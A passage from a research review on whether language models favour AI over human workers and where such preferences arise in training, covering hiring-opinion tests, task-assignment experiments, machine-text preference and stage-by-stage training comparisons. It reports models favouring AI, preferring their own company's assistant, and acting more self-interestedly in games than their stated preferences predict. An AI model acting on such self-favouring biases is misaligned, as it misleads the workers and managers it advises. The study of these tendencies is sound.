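| Have online job advertisements fallen more in exposed occupations? | Yes with all nine | 92% |
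| Do advertisements still show a fall after allowing for remote work? | Seven show a significant rise, two a small fall | 98% |

The 2% figure compares an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking with one a quarter of the way up. It reliably describes what happened to pay, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the decline, which began before ChatGPT's release. The result for advertisements shows that agreement among models can mislead. All nine models supported the same conclusion until the researchers accounted for the fact that exposed jobs can often be done from home. The nine results were not independent, because each model had identified much the same kind of office work.

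### Could the ratings echo published lists?

Yin and her co-authors call the use of language models to measure the reach of language models "circular." A model may misjudge its own abilities. Its training data may also contain the answer, because newspapers, consultants and governments have published many lists of exposed jobs. A model that rates accountants as highly exposed could be judging the tasks it was given, recalling such a list, or repeating the general idea that AI threatens office work.

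Indirect evidence suggests that the models were not simply recalling published scores. GPT-5 rated economists at five times GPT-4's 2023 figure and Claude at eight times, which would not have happened if they were repeating GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 could not have copied its own scores, but its training data probably included Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimates of which jobs computers could automate, first circulated in 2013. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) found little relationship between those estimates and GPT-4's, though both put telemarketers near the top.

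GPT-4's ratings resembled a 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues, who had asked members of the public which human abilities various AI applications could help with. GPT-4 might have learned from that index or commentary on it. It might also have produced similar ratings independently, because both exercises were about what AI could do in principle.

A general idea would be harder to detect than a copied list, and agreement between models can't rule it out. Henseke and colleagues show why by splitting a model's rating of a task into four parts:

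$$G_r = G^{*} + b + d_r + u_r$$

Here $G^{*}$ is the task's real exposure, $b$ is the error that all models share, $d_r$ is the error specific to model $r$ and related models, and $u_r$ is random error. Subtracting one model's rating from another's removes both $G^{*}$ and $b$, so disagreements between models give no information about the shared error. Averaging nine models' ratings raised the statistical reliability of the index from 0.75 to 0.96 but did not reduce $b$. If every model has learned from the same articles that AI will replace paralegals, their average rating for paralegals could be very precise but wrong.

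Researchers can check whether models share an error by comparing their ratings with outside evidence, such as records of what people use AI for. But these records may not be independent of the models' ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's measure of Claude use gives a task a score of zero unless GPT-4 had labelled it as exposed in 2023, however often people use Claude for it. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's ratings match real-world AI use better than newer models' ratings do. If that comparison used Anthropic's measure, GPT-4 had a built-in advantage.

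Another remedy is to give the model evidence to read. In one version of their test, Mouchel and colleagues supplied relevant passages from 32,000 news articles and 21,000 academic abstracts, details of working conditions, and instructions to find the step that takes most of a task's time. Adding this material changed the level of the exposure ratings more than the order of the tasks. This suggests that reading about AI affects a model's estimate of AI's abilities more than its judgment of which tasks suit AI, although the experiment added the articles, job details and instructions together. It also tested text in the prompt, not text from the model's training. The researchers acknowledge that news reports can be promotional, so a vendor's exaggeration could influence the ratings through the supplied evidence as easily as through the training data.

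A more direct test would be to reword the tasks and remove the job titles. A model that has memorised a list needs the occupation's name, or at least the familiar O\*NET wording, to recall the entry. If its ratings stayed the same after this change, it probably wouldn't be recalling particular lists, though a general belief about office work could still affect the ratings.

### From a rating to "Will AI take my job?"

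A rating alone doesn't answer a worker's question. An assistant must also decide whether faster work would mean fewer jobs, over what period, and how worried to sound. Northwestern University lists several meanings of exposure, including partial automation, higher productivity and job loss. The bookkeeper's score of 0.5 is compatible with an alarming answer ("AI can already speed up most of what you do"), a reassuring one ("no software can do your whole job") and the familiar promise that AI will "augment" people. Two assistants could therefore give opposite impressions after rating a job identically, or offer the same reassurance despite very different ratings.

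The difference in tone could come from post-training, which teaches an assistant how to speak to anxious users, while its belief about the tasks comes from pretraining. An audit of these answers would have to record tone and belief separately. The rating studies cover only belief, and they give the model a rubric and a list of 20 tasks, which few users worried about losing their jobs would do.

A high exposure score does not necessarily mean that a job will disappear, though Yin observes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger. Steele and Cruz describe how the number of US bank tellers grew between 1975 and 2010, even though cash machines took over a central part of the job. Banks opened more branches, where tellers sold financial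 products instead of handling cash. Then mobile banking arrived, and teller jobs fell by two-thirds. An exposure score from 1975 would have correctly identified the task that machines could do, but it would not have helped predict employment over the next 35 years.

Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure indices to give students and career advisers something more dependable than a single score. The indices were built from sources such as patents, public surveys, GPT-4's ratings and records of AI use, and they disagree about as much as the language models do. The most exposed occupation is the telephone operator in GPT-4's ratings, the genetic counsellor in Felten's index and the wastewater treatment operator in an index based on patents. Morticians come second in another index. Replacing language models with other methods would therefore not produce a single agreed list.

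Their solution was to average five of the indices and compare the result with pay. Healthcare practice, which includes nurses, pharmacists and physical therapists, had the most occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Skilled jobs that don't need a bachelor's degree, such as plumbing and dental hygiene, also did well. Finance, law, engineering and computing paid well but were more exposed. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink likewise gave computing and mathematical jobs the highest average score of any group. Assistants nevertheless tend to recommend AI careers. That is compatible with the scores, because a field can be exposed and still grow, but an adviser who mentions only the growth leaves out a risk.

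Some evidence supports combining indices. Lund and colleagues describe research in which a weighted combination of five predicted unemployment risk substantially better than any one of them. But Steele and Cruz took a simple average of measures that don't have a common meaning, and their own index assumes that the tasks people most often bring to Claude are 80% automatable and that tasks nobody brings to it are 5% automatable. It also rates social jobs, such as teaching, as the most exposed, because people often use Claude to plan lessons and explain ideas. Many of those users are teachers getting help with their work, so a student who wants to teach should not take that score as a warning against it.

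## Whether models favour AI over human workers: choice experiments

A model can rate accountancy as highly exposed to AI without favouring the replacement of accountants. To test whether models favour AI or human workers, researchers ask them to compare the two or to choose one for a piece of work. The models' stated opinions often differ from their choices.

### Opinions about AI in hiring

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, but some models agree with nearly anything and others reject any sweeping comparison. To address this, *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired every statement with its reverse. For example, it paired "AI-assisted hiring outperforms human-only hiring in identifying top candidates" with a statement that human-only hiring outperforms AI-assisted hiring.

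Answers ran from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2), with 0 for a refusal or a neutral reply. If $a$ is a model's average score on the original statement and $b$ its average on the mirror image, its overall preference is

$$\mu = \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

A model that agrees with both statements scores zero. Llama 4 Maverick nearly did this on another topic, where it tended to agree both that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week and that the reverse is true. Its response to the first statement alone would have suggested that it preferred five days.

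The team tested ten models from US, European and Chinese developers in 12 languages. They gave each model each hiring statement 30 times per language, varying the surrounding instructions. All ten models favoured AI-assisted hiring overall, with scores ranging from +0.29 for GLM-4.7 Flash to +1.04 for Qwen3-235B. GLM-4.7 Flash gave neutral answers about half the time.

| Model | Agreement with the original ($a$) | Disagreement with the mirror image ($-b$) | Overall ($\mu$) |
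|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.07 | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.34 | +0.97 | +0.66 |
| Mistral Large | +0.92 | +1.02 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.44 | +1.64 | +1.04 |
| Average of all ten | +0.46 | +1.00 | +0.73 |

Most of the preference comes from rejecting the claim that people do better alone. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly endorsed AI-assisted hiring. The wording may have contributed, because each statement included a brief justification and the reversed version swapped only the two sides. A reason that suits software, such as speed, would sound odd in support of human-only hiring and make that statement easier to reject.

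A model could also agree with the statement and still think that every recruiter should keep their job, because the statement compares AI-assisted recruiters with recruiters who don't have the tool. The statement is a factual claim about who finds better candidates, and the study has no benchmark for whether it is true. Guey and colleagues therefore call the result a systematic preference and reserve "bias" for legally protected attributes such as age and gender.

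They also suggest that models may lean towards AI because the question concerns their own kind of technology. They describe hiring as the only topic on which all ten models agreed, but their tables show that all ten also favoured remote work, the four-day week and female managers, and leaned towards the view that an employment gap doesn't affect performance. That last preference was stronger on average (+0.84) than the one for AI-assisted hiring, and the preference for remote work was nearly as strong (+0.65). The models may simply tend to take the newer or more progressive side in arguments about the workplace.

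The preference for AI-assisted hiring appeared in all 12 languages. Guey and colleagues think this points to a source shared by the models, such as similar training text or post-training, but they tested only finished assistants, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) studied a broader attitude, comparing the sentiment of models and of three groups of people towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Bojic's account of the project, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, dates the prompting to early January 2024, so the models are now very old. Sentiment about a future technology is also a poor guide to views on staffing, since someone can look forward to the medicines it might discover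 and still oppose layoffs.

### Choosing who gets a task

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested decisions instead of opinions. They had 800 people and 21 language models play a manager who assigns special projects either to an employee or to an AI system. For each project, the manager saw how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI, and how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual work. Across the 315 projects, the accuracy gap ranged from −35 to +35 points and the enjoyment gap from −100 to +100. Each model decided on each project 40 times.

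The researchers described the choices with a logistic model:

$$\Pr(\text{employee gets the project}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{acc}}(x_h - x_{\text{AI}}) + \beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho\big)$$

Here $x_h$ and $x_{\text{AI}}$ are the expected accuracy of the human and the AI, and $\rho$ is the employee's enjoyment. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The weights $\beta_{\text{acc}}$ and $\beta_{\text{enj}}$ measure how much accuracy and enjoyment affect the choice. The offset $\beta_0$ measures any general lean towards the employee (positive) or the AI (negative).

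The ratio of the two weights, $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$, gives an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to make up for one point of accuracy. For the 200 people in the first experiment, it was 3.46. Ignoring the offset, if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the employee's enjoyment of the project had to be about 35 points for the two to be equally likely to be chosen.

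A second experiment, with 600 other people, labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation.

| Stakes | People's exchange rate | Enjoyment that offsets a 10-point accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 35 |
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

So an employee who was 10 points less accurate but would gain 50 points of enjoyment from the project would usually get it at low or medium stakes and lose it at high stakes.

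The models changed in the same direction, but much more sharply. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did, while at high stakes 19 gave accuracy more weight. The median rise in the exchange rate between low and high stakes was 18.1 for the models and 3.2 for people. Eleven models had a high-stakes exchange rate above 20, so even the greatest possible enjoyment couldn't make up for the smallest accuracy gap in the experiment, and five never chose a more enjoyable option over a more accurate one.

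If a company let one of these models assign work, the model would probably be more considerate than most people on minor projects and stricter on important ones. The models may have treated the words "high stakes" almost as an instruction to maximise accuracy. Nine of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure wrote less of it at high stakes than at low stakes, which is consistent with following a simple rule.

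A model can give weight to employees' enjoyment without favouring human workers, because employees would dislike nearly half of the projects, and a considerate manager gives those to the AI even when the employee would do them somewhat better. The human participants cared more about sparing employees unpleasant work than about giving them pleasant work, with exchange rates of 3.01 and 4.05. Most models also treated the two differently, though six of them gave more weight to providing pleasant work. Vendors promise that AI will take the unpleasant tasks, but the human participants also gave it those tasks, so a model's making the same choice is not evidence that it learned to do so from marketing.

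The offset $\beta_0$ would be the most direct measure of favouritism, because it applies even when the two workers are equally accurate and the employee is indifferent. Collins and colleagues don't report it for people or for models, though it could be estimated from their data, since one of the 315 projects met both conditions. Models may differ in this offset. When no stakes were given, GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker, while Grok 4.20 mostly gave the employee a project only if they were better at it and would enjoy it, which left most of the contested work to the AI.

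These choices were about assigning tasks, not dismissing workers. An employee who didn't get a project carried on with their usual work, and the comprehension quiz for participants listed "Decide whether to hire or fire an employee" as a wrong answer. The scenario also left out wages and the cost of the AI, and stipulated that the employee and the AI took the same time. Researchers could adapt it to layoffs by telling the manager that the employee has no other work to return to, then measuring the accuracy gap at which the model chooses the AI.

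The managers also had exact figures for how accurate each worker would be. In a real workplace, someone has to estimate this, and an assistant that overrates AI could favour it in the estimate while seeming to decide purely on merit. The salary estimates that Trabelsi and colleagues collected suggest that this kind of error is possible, although pay is not the same as accuracy.

### Betting on an expert or an algorithm

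In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson had models judge accuracy for themselves. They adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's.

In the first experiment, eight models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane, recommending music, and hiring and firing employees. In mid-2024, all eight rated the experts higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model.

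In the second experiment, a model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease or predicting whether an offender would reoffend. It then had to bet $100 on which of them would get the next case right. In half of the trials the expert was 90% accurate and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half these accuracies were swapped.

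The models whose answers had expressed trust in experts now bet mostly on algorithms. The percentages below are for a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. They include results from a repeat of the experiment with newer models in January 2026.

| Models | Correct bets when the expert was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
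| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

When the expert was the better predictor, the smaller 2024 models did worse than chance. To check that the labels were responsible, Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with a pair of algorithms, and the models as a group showed no consistent preference. Most of the bias had gone by 2026. The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was the right choice, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

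The models' trust ratings changed even more, going from clearly favouring human experts to slightly favouring algorithms in about a year and a half. In the 2026 repeat, the average gap between experts and algorithms was close to zero for most models, and GPT-5 trusted algorithms significantly more. All six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would explain.

The older ratings seem to reflect what models learned from human writing. They tended to show the most distrust of algorithms on the tasks where people in a 2019 survey had distrusted them most, and the larger model in each family matched the human pattern more closely. Bo and colleagues suggest that the later shift may reflect better reasoning together with training text that has become more favourable to AI, but say their study can't identify the cause. Changes in post-training could also explain the shift.

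An algorithm that predicts heart disease is also quite different from a chatbot that replaces a clerk. When the researchers changed "algorithm" to "LLM agent" in 2024, the models' trust in it fell further. The models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than a plain one, but still less than a human expert. Their bets on algorithms therefore don't seem to have come from a preference for systems like themselves.

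### Preferring machine-written text

Models may also favour AI without being told that AI is involved. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films with existing human-written descriptions. Five models wrote new descriptions of the same items, then each model chose between the human and machine versions without being told which was which. To separate favouritism from a preference for better writing, the researchers also asked people to choose, assuming that better writing should appeal to both people and models.

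| Item described | Writer of the machine version | People choosing it (%) | Models choosing it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Scientific paper | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Scientific paper | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The gap was by far the largest for product advertisements, where people preferred the human version and models strongly preferred the AI version. It was much smaller for papers, and for films it disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human comparison is weak because it used only 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. All five models are now old.

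A model might choose machine-written text because it recognises its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the same data. Since the five models that wrote the descriptions were also the five that chose between them, the results form a five-by-five grid for each kind of item, with each model's choices about its own text on the diagonal. After allowing for some models writing more appealing text and some choosing machine text more often, the extra preference for one's own text is

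$$\gamma = \text{average of the 5 diagonal cells} - \text{average of the 20 other cells}.$$

For products, models chose the machine version 78.8% of the time when they had written it and 77.5% when another model had, so $\gamma$ was 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of item, $\gamma$ was 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference, but it could have missed a preference of two or three points.

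Żatuchin also found that many choices depended on the order of the two texts. In a typical run with the necessary records, the model chose the same position, first or second, in both orders for about 40% of items. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this mostly pulled the results towards 50% and may have hidden part of the preference.

So the models all prefer machine-written prose in general. One explanation, from research that Żatuchin cites, is that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. Language models tend to write predictable text, so their writing would often score higher. This preference would come from learning to predict text and wouldn't require any particular web pages about AI. It might also favour a person who writes in standard marketing phrases over one who writes plainly.

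For workers, the result concerns how they present themselves. A freelance designer who has a chatbot polish their pitch could have an advantage over one who writes every word, even if both do all their design work by hand. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to this AI help a "gate tax". They also warn that models acting as buyers could come to favour AI agents over human suppliers, but their experiments compared descriptions of the same goods, not human suppliers with AI ones.

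### Whether stated preferences predict decisions

If a model's opinions reliably predicted its choices, a developer could screen it for favouritism with a short questionnaire. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with five leading models and 72 entities that a user might give money to. They had each model choose its preferred entity from every possible pair, then checked in separate conversations whether those preferences affected its advice and its work.

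When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations followed their own rankings almost exactly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. For three of the models, refusals about favoured entities nearly always described giving as a personal decision, while over a quarter of refusals about the least favoured entities also cited neutrality.

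The models' preferences had a weak and inconsistent effect on their work. The models answered reading-comprehension questions in which a correct answer would supposedly win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when a favoured entity would benefit, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On longer agent tasks, Slama and colleagues found no effect in any of the five models. In a similar test, however, Betley and colleagues found that the recipient of the resulting donation affected how long models persisted with an agent task.

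The advice result is less surprising than the correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I choose?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to rely on their own preferences, but people often ask assistants for advice in similar terms. On this evidence, a model that favours AI-assisted hiring when asked for its preference is likely to recommend it to a manager who asks for advice. It could do so and still put as much effort into helping a manager who decides against it.

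Stated preferences seem to be a worse guide to behaviour when a decision involves evidence or competing interests. Six of the eight models in the 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues said they trusted one side and mostly bet on the other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in strategic games. When researchers measured the models' preferences directly, the models appeared to care about others and the environment, but in the games they favoured their own payoff more than those preferences predicted. The gap remained in the final round, so poor planning over several rounds can't fully explain it.

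The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different things. Slama and colleagues measured whether a model's ranking of many options carries over into its advice, while Bo and colleagues measured whether a general preference for people or algorithms carries over into a bet. Favouring AI over human workers would be a general preference, so the betting experiment is probably the closer comparison.

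### One attitude or several

If models had a single pro-AI attitude, the same ones should stand out in every test. The few models that the studies have in common show little sign of this. GPT-5 was the only model in the 2026 repeat whose average trust significantly favoured algorithms, but in the task experiment it mostly chose whichever worker was more accurate. The closely related GPT-5.2 had a slightly below-average preference for AI-assisted hiring. Llama 4 Maverick's preference on hiring was well above average, but its average trust in experts and algorithms did not differ significantly. Models' preferences about their own work, such as the liking for technical tasks that Wang and colleagues found, are a separate matter because they don't concern whether a model should replace someone.

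A few models tested in different ways can't settle the question. A much better method would be to give one set of models all of these tests and check whether a model's score on one predicts its scores on the others. For now, the results look more like several tendencies that happen to favour AI in some situations than one general preference for AI.

Those tendencies could easily have different origins. Business writing that praises new tools might teach a model to agree that AI improves hiring. The distrust of algorithms in 2024 resembled an older public attitude, which marketing would have worked against. The preference for machine-written prose could arise without any text about AI, and the strict choices at high stakes may come more from how models respond to instructions than from anything they learned about workers. Removing AI marketing from the training text might therefore change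 what a model says about hiring software without changing which job applicant's prose it prefers.

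## Where in training the tendencies arise: comparisons of training stages

Researchers can look for the origins of these tendencies by comparing a model with its own earlier versions. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can ask every copy the same question and see where the answer changes. If the base model already ranks AI careers first, post-training can't be the original cause. If AI careers rank first only after preference optimisation, that stage at least contributed to the ranking.

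### The trouble with questioning a base model

A base model given the question "What is the best career right now?" may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that models early in pretraining often failed to give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, even after five worked examples.

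One way around this is to supply an unfinished sentence, as Lu and colleagues did with "My job is to". Another is to read the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers instead of the text it writes. But a model might give answer A a probability of 0.03% and answer B 0.01%, which makes A three times as likely as B even though the model would almost certainly write something else.

In a study of seven base models and their post-trained versions, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) checked the combined probability of the permitted answers, $P(A) + P(B)$. It was at least 99% for six of the base models and 0.04% for the other, Mistral 7B. Even when this figure is high, a base model that splits evenly between A and B may have no preference, or may have one that the question doesn't bring out. A neutral result from a base model is therefore weaker evidence than a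 clear preference.

The label "base model" isn't always reliable. The published base version of GLM 4 behaved so unlike the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect its training included instruction-style data, though they couldn't verify this.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

An anonymous paper under review in 2026, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, is the study closest to the question. Trabelsi and colleagues say it traces the origins of AI recommendations. They report one of its findings, that models recommend AI more often when a question asks for the "best" or "top" option and refers to the present. Every question in their audit had this wording, so the audit's figure of 61% for career lists is probably high.

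Wording similarly affects which brands models name. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three versions of the prompt asked the model to name, choose or recommend a brand and reply with only its name. In a fourth, the model made recommendations freely and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

| What the model had to do | How often it gives the brand it usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common answer differs from the brand they usually name |
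|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Make recommendations, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

Models that had to name a running shoe brand mostly said Nike, but when they picked one after making a list of recommendations, they mostly chose Brooks. Their choices shifted away from other market leaders too, from Chrome to Firefox, Delta to Singapore Airlines and WhatsApp to Signal. The brand a model usually named still appeared in 83% of its lists. When it did appear, the model picked it 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw from the list.

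To find out where this shift begins, Parikh used three model series with a published version for each training stage: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Their base models already associated some brands with advice. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. In 16 categories, finished models recommend a different brand from the one they name. Each base model gave the recommended brand a larger share when the sentence was worded as advice in 7 to 10 of these categories, depending on the model, and a smaller share in at most one.

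Parikh then gave every version the same lists of three brands, began its reply with "I'd pick" and recorded the probability it gave each brand. The percentages below compare the brand that finished models usually pick with the one they usually name, so 50% means no preference. They cover the 26 categories where those brands differ.

| Model | Base model | After training on example conversations | Change at DPO (90% interval) |
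|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Training on example conversations made little difference to the pick. DPO changed it in all three series, and the later reinforcement learning had little further effect.

A different measure in the same paper gives pretraining more of the credit. If $A$ is the brand that models usually name and $B$ the one they usually pick, the effect of asking for a recommendation is

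$$D = \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{recommend})}{P(A \mid \text{recommend})} - \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{name})}{P(A \mid \text{name})}.$$

For Tulu, $D$ was 1.76 in the base model and 2.47 after DPO, so asking for a recommendation typically multiplied the odds in favour of Brooks over Nike, or their equivalents, by about 5.8 before any post-training and by about 11.8 after DPO. On this log scale, roughly 70% of the effect was present after pretraining. The comparison is rough because the base model was completing text and the later version was answering in a chat.

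There are other reasons not to attribute the whole shift to DPO. When Parikh had OLMo 3 7B write its answers instead of reading its probabilities, the picks barely moved during DPO and changed only during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already shifted before DPO, during training on example conversations. All three series come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, moved in the same direction between its base and final versions (from 58% to 79%), but it has no published versions in between.

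### How preference data can change a choice it never mentions

The DPO training data contained almost no brand recommendations. Parikh searched the public data for requests that mentioned one of the 26 categories alongside a word such as "recommend" or "best". In the 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3, the search found three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the brand finished models pick. The search could have missed indirect associations, but there were clearly too few examples to teach a model 26 preferences.

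The change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. When choosing a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after training on example conversations and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this. DPO may teach the model a general idea of what a good answer is like, which leads it to favour options it associates with discernment or expertise.

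Parikh suspects that this taste comes from whatever decides which answers are better. For these models, that was mostly other models. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data. A model also judged half of OLMo 3's pairs, while in the other half an answer from Qwen 3 32B was assumed to be better than one from a much smaller model.

DPO moved Tulu 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14) towards GPT-4o's favourite brands in categories where GPT-4o's recommendation differed from the favourite of Tulu's base model, as expected if models pick up the brand preferences of the model that rated their training data. The version of GPT-4o that Parikh could query was newer than the one that had rated the data, so its favourites only approximate those of the original rater. A similar test of the OLMo models, with Qwen as the teacher, found changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

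The effects of web text are harder to separate from those of post-training when GPT-4o rates the student model's answers. GPT-4o was also pretrained, and may have learned from the web that serious runners wear Brooks. If it then gives higher ratings to answers with similar associations, web text influences the student through those ratings, and this appears in a comparison of stages as an effect of post-training.

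### Treating AI as one of the brands

What happened with Brooks could also happen with AI careers. The model would learn to associate AI with phrases such as "a promising career" in pretraining, and preference optimisation would strengthen the association even if the preference data contained no career advice. A developer who found no pro-AI advice in that data could therefore be wrong to conclude that post-training played no part.

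The brand results don't clearly predict whether DPO would move AI up or down. In all three series, DPO tended to give the largest boost to brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. If AI is a less obvious career choice that sounds well informed, like Brooks among running shoes, DPO should raise it. If years of headlines have made AI the obvious choice, like Nike, DPO might instead favour something like actuarial science or prosthetics. DPO did not demote every obvious answer, though. In the 16 categories where finished models kept the brand they usually name, that brand's share did not fall.

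Researchers could ask the version of OLMo from each training stage to name a career, then to recommend one, and compare the probability of AI jobs with that of nursing or accountancy. They would also need to search the preference data again, because people often ask chatbots about careers and AI, and such questions may be more common in it than questions about shoes.

Parikh's study included AI as one of its 42 categories. When recommending an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models, however, recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so at least at Google, the preference did not extend to all of the company's products. A preference for their own company's assistant would not explain a shared preference for AI careers, because recommending a machine learning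 job does not promote one company's assistant over another's.

### Preferences between countries

Bladon and Bent found a larger effect of post-training on how models judge disputes between countries. They gave models short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft after it strayed across the border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They then asked which had acted less justifiably, a safeguard like BiasLab's reversed statements. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios where models usually named a different country for each question, and average over both orders of the countries.

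The researchers reported the results as log-odds, $\log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{opponent})$. Zero is neutral, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour. These are the scores for the four Chinese developers' models, with questions in English:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
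| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Post-training moved the three Western models (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore moved in the direction expected from their developer's home region. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the changes gave stronger evidence ($p = 0.032$), but Qwen's change was by far the largest.

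The count is less reliable than it looks because two of the six base models are doubtful. Mistral's hardly ever gave a permitted answer, and GLM's may not be a true base model. Without them, four of five moved in the expected direction. "Home region" is also a loose description. Mistral is French, but its post-trained version favoured France only in French (+0.45) and disfavoured it in English (−1.46).

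Qwen's result is much harder to dismiss. Its base model almost always gave a permitted answer, so the test could have detected a strong preference, but it found none. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, had pretrained it mainly on Chinese text, so anyone who attributes a model's opinions to web text would expect it to favour China. Yet when Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, it chose China and its opponents almost equally often. The probabilities at the point of choice still favoured China, but less strongly (+0.84).

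The researchers also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while Mistral preferred Bretherland. Since neither country exists, the preference must depend partly on the name's associations. Such associations might also explain why an AI job title raises a model's salary estimate, and invented job titles would be one way to check.

Despite the paper's title, Bladon and Bent can't establish that humans are responsible, because the developers don't disclose enough about post-training to show which part caused the change or whether anyone intended it. Parikh's examples show that the judges may not be human.

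### Associations that post-training leaves alone

Social stereotypes develop differently during training. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 saved versions of models from every stage of training. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and measured how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. This test suits base models well because it doesn't require them to answer a question.

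In OLMo 2 1B, the stereotype score rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills, and then levelled off. Midtraining and post-training changed the overall score little, though some kinds of stereotype shifted slightly.

Yahia and colleagues also compared the models' preferences with samples of their pretraining text. For two words $u$ and $v$, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

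$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)},$$

which is positive when the words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Where the text linked a group more strongly with the stereotyped word than with its opposite, the model tended to do the same. The correlation was absent before training began, became significant within the first 2,000 steps of pretraining and largely persisted through post-training.

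The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that produce a stereotype. They added noise to its internal representation of a word such as "Italy", which disrupted the preference, then restored the original activity one position at a time to see how much of the preference came back. In some runs, they restored a base model with activity from its post-trained version, or the reverse. Post-training largely preserved which parts mattered.

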